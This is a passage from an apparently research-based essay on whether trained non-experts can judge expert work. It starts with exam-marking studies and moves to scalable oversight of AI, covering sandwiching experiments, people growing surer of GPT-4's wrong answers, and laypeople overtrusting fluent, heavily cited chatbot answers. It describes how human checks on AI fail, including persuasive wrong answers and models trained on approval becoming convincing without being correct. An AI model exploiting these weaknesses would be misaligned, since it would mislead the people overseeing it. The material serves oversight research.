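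The same course would do less for people judging a research report from an AI system. Trainees could learn that a trial with biased randomisation deserves a 2 for method. But a report might describe a trial that gave a drug to patients born on even dates and a placebo to the rest, which may look random to a newcomer. To recognise the problem, the trainee has to know that a doctor could tell from a patient's date of birth which treatment they would get, and might leave out sicker patients who were due to get the drug. A trainer can explain this flaw in a minute, but a trainee who has learned only a list of flaws will have trouble with one that isn't on it.

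## Can trained outsiders mark as well as subject experts?

Examination boards in England train large teams of markers for every set of papers, using a method much like frame-of-reference training. Markers have traditionally been teachers of the subject. When some subjects ran short of them, the boards wanted to know whether other people could do the work, so researchers gave teachers and non-teachers the same training and the same scripts to mark. This is the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether outsiders can learn to judge as well as experts.

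The reference standard is usually the mark given by the exam paper's most senior marker, the principal examiner or chief marker. At a training meeting, the principal examiner goes through the marking scheme question by question, and the markers practise on real answers and discuss them. Each marker then marks a sample alone, and a senior examiner checks it. The marker can start on the main batch only if their marks are close enough to the standard.

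### Two days' training in English

Royal-Dawson and Baird (2013), in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, compared 57 markers of a national English test for 14-year-olds. All had degrees in English, but 17 had never taught, 16 were trainee teachers, 15 had taught for at least three years without marking examinations, and 9 had both taught and marked. The markers trained for two days, practised with feedback from a supervisor, and then marked the same 98 pupils' papers. The test had short reading questions, a long writing task, and a reading and a writing task on Shakespeare.

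| | Graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with chief marker, whole test | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation, Shakespeare reading task | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, Shakespeare writing task | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average distance from chief marker, out of 100 marks | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Pupils given the same level as by chief marker | 59% | 61% | 63% | 59% |

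On the ordinary reading and writing questions, the graduates' marks correlated with the chief marker's about as well as the other markers' did. The graduates did significantly worse on the two Shakespeare tasks, which lowered their correlation for the whole test. But their marks were no further from the chief marker's than the experienced markers' were, and they placed just as many pupils at the right level. The experienced markers may have ranked pupils more accurately but marked too harshly or too generously overall, which a correlation doesn't measure.

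The graduates presumably knew their Shakespeare, but Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that they didn't know what pupils had learned in class or what to expect of a 14-year-old. A newcomer can therefore know the subject well and still misjudge work because the standard depends on local knowledge.

The graduates also varied more. On the Shakespeare reading task, their individual correlations ran from 0.65 to 0.90, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the experienced markers, so the best graduate did slightly better than every experienced marker. Boards rehire good markers and drop poor ones, which probably explains some of the experienced group's advantage, and they could select newcomers the same way.

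In a much larger study, *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010), 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other subjects marked answers from GCSE English, an exam that pupils take at 16. Overall, the four groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers. Some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners.

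The Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, which was then responsible for England's national tests, viewed what appears to be the same study less favourably. Its *Research into marking quality* (2009) reports that the examiners marked more reliably than both groups of undergraduates, and concludes that subject knowledge and some teaching experience are important. Both accounts could be right, because a group can be neither too harsh nor too generous on average and still contain many erratic markers. Erratic marking matters more than the group's average for a candidate whose paper goes to only one marker.

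QCA also reports that the training led markers to use a narrower range of marks, although it was meant to encourage them to use the full range. An evaluator who becomes reluctant to give very low scores may rate a dangerous AI answer as merely mediocre.

### What the marking scheme does for the marker

Science papers make it easier to see which questions need an expert. For some questions, the marker only has to match a word or number to one in the marking scheme. One school physics question asked how much energy three lamps use in 12 hours. The scheme gave the answer as 0.65 kilowatt-hours and listed other possible answers, such as 648, which comes from forgetting to convert watts to kilowatts. A marker can apply this scheme without knowing any physics. Other questions ask for an explanation, and the marker has to decide whether an unfamiliar wording means the same as the one in the scheme,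 or work out where the candidate's reasoning went wrong.

Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, tested how accurately five groups of seven to nine people marked 23 biology questions for 16-year-olds. After practice and feedback, everyone marked the same 50 answers to each question. The researchers counted how often each marker awarded exactly the same mark as the principal examiner. All the groups marked the 13 simple questions with near-perfect accuracy. The last column of the table is an estimate of accuracy on the 10 complex questions, calculated from the overall average by assuming perfect accuracy on the simple ones.

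| Markers | Exact agreement, all questions | Implied agreement, complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Biology teachers | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Biology graduates | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Graduates in other subjects | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Non-graduates | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The real figures for the complex questions are probably a little higher, since the markers made a few mistakes on the simple ones. Even so, the non-graduates seem to have given the wrong mark about twice as often as the examiners on questions that required judgement. This difference is much smaller in an average over the whole exam paper, because anybody could mark more than half the questions.

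The best predictor of a marker's accuracy on the complex questions was their highest level of education in any subject, followed by their education in a relevant subject, teaching experience and marking experience. Suto and Nádas think markers mainly need to follow instructions and interpret the marking scheme as its author intended, which graduates in general may be good at. The groups were small, so the exact order of these factors is uncertain, and the people with marking experience also tended to be better educated.

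*The 'Marking Expertise' projects* (Suto and Nadas) had already compared experienced examiners in GCSE mathematics and physics with graduates who had neither taught nor marked. All the markers had relevant degrees. After training, the two groups' accuracy differed significantly on only one of 20 mathematics questions and two of 13 physics questions. *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) used the same data to measure how much the markers had improved after a single meeting of five to six hours. Each group in the table had six people.

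| Exact agreement with principal examiner | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics examiners | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics graduates | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Physics examiners | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Physics graduates | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In both subjects, the meeting almost closed the gap between the graduates and the examiners. The graduates gained most on the complex questions, where their agreement rose from 0.79 to 0.87 in mathematics and from 0.67 to 0.77 in physics. There was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The later answers were also different from the earlier ones, but easier answers probably don't explain the graduates' gains, because the examiners improved less. Powers, Kubota and colleagues (1998), in *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)*, similarly found that training made people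 score essays more accurately, especially if they were inexperienced.

The form of the training may matter less. Suto and colleagues also studied 29 experienced examiners marking a biology paper for older pupils. Each group received a different two of three kinds of training: a meeting, personal feedback by post and telephone, and a set of marked scripts with the senior examiner's notes. Agreement rose from 0.74 to between 0.77 and 0.80, and no pairing was significantly better than the others. If newcomers respond as these experienced examiners did, an employer could train evaluators with annotated examples instead of expensive meetings. But this study had no untrained group either.

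Markers were poor judges of how well they had learned to mark. In mathematics, Suto and Nadas found no relationship between people's confidence in their marking and their accuracy. In physics, more confident examiners tended to be more accurate, but more confident graduates tended to be less accurate. Each of these correlations comes from six people and could easily be a fluke. People's belief that they understood the marking scheme was no better a guide to their accuracy. In physics, though not in mathematics, markers' accuracy on simple questions strongly predicted their accuracy on complex ones, so a short test could help to select physics markers.

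Even teachers agree much less with senior examiners when questions are open. QCA describes a study in which Australian teachers marked an English reading test, using senior examiners' marks as the correct ones. Depending on the question, the teachers gave the correct mark 87% to 99% of the time when the mark scheme closely prescribed the answer, but 49% to 62% when pupils could answer freely. An AI system's research report is much more like an answer to an open question.

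Royal-Dawson and Baird propose that machines or trained people without subject knowledge mark questions that have an exhaustive marking scheme. People who know the subject would mark questions that have a vague scheme, and teachers would mark those that also depend heavily on what pupils learn in class. A company could divide the checking of AI output in a similar way.

### How much did these outsiders already know?

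Most of the "outsiders" knew the subject and lacked only experience of teaching and examining. Someone with a mathematics degree, for example, can solve every problem in an examination for 16-year-olds. The experiments in mathematics and physics therefore show that people who can do the work themselves need only about a day to learn to mark it to a shared standard. They don't show that someone who can't do mathematics could learn to mark it.

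The biology non-graduates and the undergraduates who marked English without studying it are closer to real outsiders, but most of them had probably taken similar subjects at school. They could also read the answers, whereas a newcomer to algebraic geometry may not understand a single sentence of a research paper in the field.

The outsiders also had a marking scheme for an expert-written question whose likely answers were known in advance. The expert had to think through the problem only once, and thousands of scripts could then go to less expert markers. This division of labour would work well if an AI system answered the same question thousands of times. But if each output answers a new question, somebody has to write a new scheme every time, which may take as much expertise as judging the answer directly.

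Essays are a better test of how little training a marker might need, because there is no list of right answers. However, most educated adults can already tell a clear argument from a muddled one. In one experiment, researchers recruited 48 people online, almost none with much marking experience. The recruits scored 20 essays from a college-level test on a scale from 1 to 6, and saw the correct score immediately after each one. This took 32 minutes on average. Only 18 of the 48 met the required standard, and 14 of those then marked 100 more essays.

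The typical newcomer's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the average score from 16 experienced markers, compared with 0.88 for the typical experienced marker. This comparison slightly favours the experienced markers, since their own scores were part of the average. But the newcomers' scores predicted how well the writer had done on another essay and on a test of reading and verbal reasoning about as well as the experienced markers' scores did. The newcomers' scores were also less closely related to essay length, so the newcomers had not simply rewarded people for writing more.

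Half an hour was therefore enough to produce useful essay markers, but only after the researchers had rejected most of the applicants. The selection seems to have been worthwhile, since even among the 14 who marked the other essays, those who did better in training were considerably more accurate later (a correlation of 0.73).

### Ranking without a marking scheme

Some qualities, such as originality or conceptual understanding, are hard to define in a marking scheme. In comparative judgement, markers avoid this problem by deciding only which of two pieces of work is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone described the idea in 1927, and its advocates argue that people are better at comparing two things than at measuring one thing against a standard.

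To turn these choices into scores, researchers assume that each piece of work has an unknown quality. If script A has quality a and script B has quality b, the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. If the scripts are equally good, the chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is about 73%, and if A is ahead by 2, about 88%. A computer then finds the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable.

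Suppose judges prefer script A to script B three times out of four, and B to script C just as often. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a lead of 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set A at 1.1, B at 0 and C at −1.1. The formula then predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even though nobody has compared them. Judges can therefore rank a large set of scripts without seeing every possible pair. AI developers often use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

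Jones and Alcock, in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, used the method to see how well people could rank mathematics they had never studied. First-year mathematics students at a British university had 15 minutes to write a page about this function of two variables:

f(x, y) = 0 if x is negative; x² if x and y are both zero or more; −x if x is zero or more and y is negative

Students had to describe the function's limits, continuity and partial derivatives. A good answer would point out that the function has a jump. When x is 2, for example, the function equals 4 if y is zero, but −2 if y is even slightly below zero. An answer that called the function continuous everywhere was wrong, however well the student had laid it out.

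Three groups then compared pairs of answers and decided which answer in each pair showed better conceptual understanding. The experts were mathematics lecturers and postgraduates. The students judged one another's work. The novices were nine social science postgraduates who had never taken a calculus course. They got up to half an hour's training in the software and had tried ranking three of the answers beforehand, but nobody taught them any calculus. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used 1,217 judgements each from the novices, each half of the students and each half of the experts, all on the same 168 answers.

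| Rankings | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the experts and the other half | 0.86 | about 83% |
| Students and experts | 0.77 | about 78% |
| Novices and experts | 0.64 | about 72% |

The last column converts each correlation to the share of randomly chosen pairs that both rankings would put in the same order, assuming the scores follow bell curves. Two unrelated rankings would agree on 50% of pairs. The novices did better than Jones and Alcock had expected, and were not far behind people taking the course.

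The novices' ranking was also the most internally consistent. On a measure where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.97, while the two halves of the expert group scored 0.93 and 0.89. The software used earlier choices to help decide which pairs to show, which may have inflated these scores, but it did so for everyone. An employer with no expert rankings for comparison might have concluded from these scores that the novices were the best judges.

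### When neat answers are better answers

The novices could not follow the mathematics, so Jones and Alcock looked for what else could have guided them. They used the file size of each scanned page as a rough measure of how much the student had written. File size had a correlation of 0.45 with both the experts' ranking and the novices'. In interviews afterwards, the experts gave mathematical reasons and also commented on presentation. For example, one marked an answer down for wrongly calling the function continuous at all points. The novices talked only about presentation. One preferred an answer with clearer diagrams while admitting, "I don't really understand the maths of it".

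Length alone can't explain the novices' success, though. If length were all the two rankings had in common, their correlation would be about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20, instead of 0.64. File size is a crude measure of length, so length may have mattered more than this calculation suggests. Neatness, layout and diagrams are other likely cues. The novices may also have noticed whether an explanation seemed to make sense, which is closer to real evaluation.

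These surface features worked because of how the students had produced their answers. In a 15-minute test, a student who understands the function has more to write about it, while a confused student may cross things out and run out of ideas. Before the test, lecturers had also advised the students to consider whether their diagrams were clear and their layout helped the reader. But the grades depended on the experts' ranking, so students had little to gain from impressing only people who knew no calculus.

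AI output doesn't meet these conditions, because a model can produce a long, tidy answer with headings and diagrams whether or not it has solved the problem. If every answer looks like that, presentation doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad. It becomes misleading if a developer trains the model on the preferences of novices who like fluent answers even when they are wrong. The 0.64 is therefore probably too high an estimate of how well novices can rank AI-written mathematics.

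An employer can partly check for this by comparing how closely evaluators' scores and experts' scores follow the length of the answers. If the evaluators' scores follow length much more closely, the evaluators are probably relying on it too heavily. In the calculus test, the correlation with length was 0.45, which was not a concern because the experts' ranking had the same correlation.

### How much does it help to combine several novices?

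If one novice is unreliable, an employer could hire ten and average their scores. As with the pigeons' votes, this helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each evaluator's scores have a correlation of r with the real quality of the work, and any two evaluators' scores have a correlation of ρ with each other. If all the evaluators' scores have the same spread, the average of k evaluators has a correlation with real quality of

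r ÷ √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k)

The expression under the square root is the variance of the average score, if each evaluator's scores have a variance of 1. Averaging reduces this variance because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but whatever the evaluators have in common remains, including their shared mistakes. As k grows, the expression approaches ρ, so the correlation can never exceed r ÷ √ρ.

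The table gives the results for evaluators whose individual scores have a correlation of only 0.4 with real quality:

| Number of evaluators | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Upper limit | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The evaluators in the two columns are equally good individually, but a group of ten who agree less with one another is much better than a group of ten who agree more. If two of these evaluators' scores had only real quality in common, they would correlate at 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 means that something else is making them agree, possibly a shared liking for long answers. This is another reason to be wary of high inter-rater reliability among people who have little domain skill.

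The novices' correlation of 0.64 with the experts in the calculus experiment already came from combining nine people's judgements. If their reported internal consistency of 0.97 is accurate, there was almost no random error left to remove, and many more judgements of the same kind would have raised the correlation only to about 0.65 (0.64 ÷ √0.97). Even if their true consistency was as low as 0.8, the limit would be about 0.72, still below the students' 0.77.

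Combining several people's marks works better when the markers understand the work. Examination boards check their markers by slipping in scripts that a senior examiner has already marked, so many people mark the same script. The English board OCR had 10,786 such scripts, from 724 papers taken between 2015 and 2018. Cambridge researchers compared the markers without assuming that the senior examiner was right, by checking how well the marks predicted the same candidates' results in their other examinations.

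One ordinary examiner's marks predicted results in other subjects less well than the senior examiner's. The average of two was almost as good, and the average of three or more was slightly better. Averaging the marks of everyone who had marked each script raised the correlation from 0.788 to 0.793 in science and mathematics, and from 0.744 to 0.771 in subjects such as history, where markers have more room to disagree. Predicting results in other subjects is only an indirect test of good marking, because markers who respond to general ability instead of knowledge of the subject might do well on it. But it suggests that a senior examiner marks about as well as two or three ordinary ones averaged together.

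This doesn't mean that three novices can mark as well as one expert. The ordinary examiners were professionals who had trained on the paper, and much of their disagreement probably came from individual opinion or carelessness, which averaging removes. Averaging can't remove an error that most of the judges share. One of the calculus students complained that at least half of the answers they had read called the function continuous everywhere, and that the people who wrote them would now be judging everyone else's. If most of the judges believe the function is continuous everywhere, adding more judges like them makes the correct answer more likely to lose.

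Combining verdicts is also less useful if the evaluators influence one another. QCA cites research in which senior markers who could see a script's original marks tended to adjust them slightly instead of marking the script afresh. In one study, double marking worked better when the second marker received a clean copy, but the improvement was so small that QCA did not think it worth the cost. Evaluators of AI output should record their own verdicts before they see anyone else's.

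## How well do people without domain skill judge AI output?

The novices who ranked the calculus answers were judging students' work, where neatness was a useful clue. To measure how well people without domain skill judge AI output, researchers need a task on which the AI system has information the evaluators lack, and someone else who can check the evaluators' judgments.

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed an experimental design for studying this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts have to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts take part only at the end, when they check the results. For example, people who know hardly any French might supervise a model that translates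 English into French, and bilingual people would then check the translations. If AI systems outperform the best experts, everyone will be in the non-experts' position, but in the experiment someone can still tell the non-experts what they got wrong.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) used this design. Non-experts steered a model through software tasks, and experts judged how closely the result matched what the non-experts had wanted.

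### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried the design on two sets of four-option questions. One set came from MMLU, which contains exam questions from high school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, asked about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot from Anthropic and another 100 without it. The researchers used answer keys in place of experts.

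| Questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did clearly better than people alone or the model alone. They reported questioning the model to check its answers. On the exam questions, some asked it whether each option was true or false, and restarted the conversation each time so that it couldn't simply repeat its earlier answer. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

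Participants were also too confident. On the exam questions where their combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

The experiment had only ten participants, five on each task, and the researchers left out the best one on each. These two had scored 84% and 89% without the model, better than the model itself, so they weren't the non-experts the design requires. The other participants saw the right answer after every question, which people supervising a superhuman system could not do.

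### Did the participants judge the answers or already know them?

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. People who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The same pattern appeared in transcripts from a replication with a stronger model.

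Recchia and colleagues suggest that a much simpler strategy may explain some of the gain: people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. The transcripts don't prove this, since anyone would ask more about a question they find hard. But the strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose each participant really knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the other 57%. Alone, they would score

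0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57

which is what they did score. If they instead copied the model on the questions they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.755

Their actual score with the model was 75.4%. The calculated score is a little too high, because the model was probably right less often on the questions that people found hard. Still, the calculation shows that people could have reached 75.4% without ever distinguishing the model's good answers from its bad ones.

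The same calculation for the short stories gives 72%, less than the 77% that people achieved. In this task, people could check the model's answers against the story, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers. I think the story task is the better evidence that non-experts can supervise a model, though only for claims they can look up in a text.

Someone who contributes only what they already know is useful as long as the model lacks that knowledge. As models improve, fewer of their mistakes will be about things a non-expert knows.

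### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In the preliminary one, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions while chatting with an OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both options. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's own score. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer and earlier version of the paper, adds that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

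For the main experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave them much more time. Each person answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into.

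GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. The people with the suggestions were right on 73%, and the people without them on 74%. This difference was not significant overall, but in the first of two batches the people with the suggestions did significantly worse.

More worryingly, on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, people in both groups became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching the question. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so the research was of some use, but on these questions it moved them, on average, toward the wrong answer.

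The reason may be that many participants took a lack of contradiction as support. One wrote in their notes that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But most of the statements in a wrong answer can be true. A wrong answer about hearsay might describe the rule and its exceptions correctly but misapply one of the exceptions to the facts. Someone who looks up the exceptions will find that they exist and trust the conclusion more. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe information that supports what one already thinks.

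GPT-4's suggestions often didn't help with this. For each question GPT-4 had got wrong, an expert in the field judged how many of its six suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The average was only 39%. Many of the suggestions would also have taken far longer than 20 minutes to follow up properly.

Recchia and colleagues tested two very simple forms of help, on questions with only two options, and they write that the lack of a benefit is weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test, for example, debates over several rounds in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. The bias might also be weaker when the judge is an expert or the answers are easier to check. However, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model's own answer and explanation.

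### Skilled non-experts with the whole web

The freelancers may have lacked the scientific training to make good use of the web. A harder test of this is GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", and people tried them before the set's release. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than 30 minutes on average and got 34% right. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. The non-experts were far from ignorant, as a speaker in *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes experts trying one another's questions to make sure that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

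Guessing would give 25%, so a score of 34% is equivalent to knowing 12% of the answers and guessing the rest. By the same calculation, the experts knew 53%. Half an hour with a search engine therefore did very little to replace training in the right science. But the non-experts saw only the answer options, without worked solutions. A good explanation might have helped them, or a persuasive wrong one misled them.

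This is now history as far as the models are concerned. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. When the researchers released the questions, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a comparison of current models, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a similar comparison, no longer includes new models because the leading ones are all near the top. (The human scores of 65% and 34% come from the full set, so one can't compare them directly with 96.3%. Experts would score higher on Diamond, because the people who selected it threw out the questions that experts had got wrong.)

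Sandwiching requires experts who reliably know more than the model, and for questions like these, such people are now hard to find. If a chemist's only aim is to be right as often as possible, it also makes more sense to copy GPT-6 Astra's answer to a physics question than to spend half an hour checking it.

### When does it pay to overrule the model?

Deferring to the model is a surprisingly hard strategy to beat. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people would have scored at least as well if they had accepted every answer without reading it. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people usually lowered the score.

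The reason is that a judge who overrules the model can turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose there are two options, so that overruling the model means choosing the other one. Let w be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and let H and F again be the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects. The judge gains wH and loses (1 − w)F, and so does better than deference only if

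H ÷ F > (1 − w) ÷ w

Evaluator B rejected 6 of 10 wrong answers and 8 of 90 right ones, so B's H ÷ F is 6.75. The table shows how B would do when judging three models with the same skill and threshold.

| Model's accuracy | H ÷ F needed to beat deference | Accuracy if B overrules | Wrong answers B catches | Wrong answers caught by deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 83% | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | 9 | 88% | 60% | 0% |
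| 96% | 24 | 90% | 60% | 0% |

B is equally skilled in all three cases, but improves on the weakest model and makes the other two worse. If B overruled only the most suspicious answers, the losses would be smaller, but B would also catch fewer errors.

People in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment scored 74%. Someone with almost no ability to spot GPT-4's errors could score about that, but so could someone who caught half of its 12 errors and wrongly overruled 6 or 7 of its 36 right answers. A study of oversight should therefore report hit and false-alarm rates, and compare the overall score with the score from accepting every AI answer.

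An employer can avoid this problem by having a judge like B flag answers instead of overruling them. In the batch of 100 answers with 10 errors, an expert who rechecked the 14 that B flagged would see 6 of the errors and could restore the 8 good answers, but would not see the other 4 errors. If B had accepted all of the model's answers, B would have flagged nothing, even if B's overall score was good.

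Deferring to the model also fails badly when the model isn't set up to give the right answer. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and others in which researchers assigned AI advisers an answer to argue for, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with the stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

### Experts and non-experts on the same output

Few researchers have given the same AI output to experts and non-experts and counted the errors each group found. Several have compared the groups' ratings, which are weaker evidence of how well people spot errors, because someone can notice an error and still give a high mark for a clear and helpful answer.

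In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had an earlier language model answer 150 questions from patients on a telemedicine website. Four physicians judged 44% of the answers to have low accuracy. The researchers then showed a sample of the answers, along with answers from the website's doctors, to 300 members of the public. On average, people rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they were likely to follow the advice, even when it was potentially harmful. In the first experiment, 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

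The comparison is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the other said "yes", so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were also brief and sometimes carelessly typed, and people found the AI answers easier to understand, so they may have marked the doctors down for their writing.

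Yao, Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with much harder work in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026). They asked six models to plan a study that would use public genetic data to predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Each model worked with and without a package of instructions and analysis tools for medical research. Two experts and four people who knew biomedicine but not this specialty rated the 21 results from 1 to 7.

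| Change in rating with the package | Experts | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +1.25 | +0.23 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.00 | +1.68 |

The non-specialists were very impressed by a change in Kimi's work that made no difference to the experts, and they hardly noticed the largest improvement the experts saw. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made Kimi's work more readable and better organised without fixing its scientific problems. That is plausible, but the data are weak evidence. Each row compares one or two results with two others, the groups filled in different questionnaires, and the experts disagreed so much that their ratings may be mostly noise. The researchers also work for the company that supplied the package.

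*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how experts check AI answers about scientific papers. One expert went back to the paper to see whether the system had cited the right sections. A non-expert could learn to do that in minutes. Another expert noticed that an answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. The answer doesn't mention that the states exclude each other, so a non-expert wouldn't know to look that up.

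Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors.

For law, most of the evidence is about how people use AI advice, not how well they judge it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court are more likely than lawyers to phrase questions in ways that cause the model to make errors, and less likely to notice those errors. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who had taken legal advice from AI systems, found that they rarely checked the advice systematically. But the study covers only people who chose to write about their experience, and people who never suspected a problem would have had less reason to post.

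Students seem to cope better with faulty code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers gave students working on programming problems AI-written code with small bugs added. The 917 students succeeded in about 90% of 2,636 sessions. That figure isn't the share of bugs they noticed, and the study had no comparison group of professional programmers. A student can run a program and see that it gives the wrong result, but a patient can't safely test medical advice that way.

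### Length, citations and confidence

People also miss errors that they could have caught without special training. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The questions were mostly about public events and everyday problems in Portugal, such as refunds for a delayed bus. In the last round, some questions were traps about things that don't exist.

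The evaluators tended to treat a long answer with many references as a good one. They sometimes gave high marks for credibility when the references were out of date, irrelevant or impossible to open. They rarely objected to irrelevant material, and often wanted more detail than the question had asked for. They also mixed up the criteria, for example marking an answer down for correctness because it lacked depth. One trap question asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini pointed this out but still gave a speculative list of changes, and none of the evaluators reported a problem.

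Another trap was about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels. Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes and cited real, credible sources. But the sources were about subjects that such a summit might have discussed, not about the summit itself. A reader would have to open them and look for the event to discover this. Counting the references or checking that the links work would make the answer seem more reliable.

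The study is limited because its evaluators were three members of the research team, all from the field of communication, and because the researchers reported examples and patterns instead of the share of errors found. It had no expert group for comparison, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from a lack of domain skill. Most of the trouble probably had other causes, since opening a link requires no domain skill. The evaluators had a lot of text to get through and often went by their general impression, as busy people at work are likely to do with AI output.

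Such impressions are less useful than with student work, because a chatbot's answer can be fluent and specific throughout and still contain one false statement among twenty true ones. Training a model on human approval can make this worse by making its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

The model's stated confidence may not help either. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI systems 60 cases on Indian contract law. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 6.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10. It often applied rules that were correct before the law changed. A lawyer who knew about the change would see the mistake at once, but a non-lawyer who looked up the rule might well find an old web page with the same outdated rule.

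## How reliable are experts as the standard?

Researchers usually measure how well non-experts judge AI output by comparing their verdicts with those of experts, and a training course would probably use experts' verdicts as feedback. If the experts are often wrong, the scores will be misleading and trainees will learn the experts' mistakes. How often experts contradict one another gives a first indication of how often they are wrong.

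### How often experts agree about AI output

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers to clinical questions were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, was 0.60 for correctness and 0.21 for difficulty.

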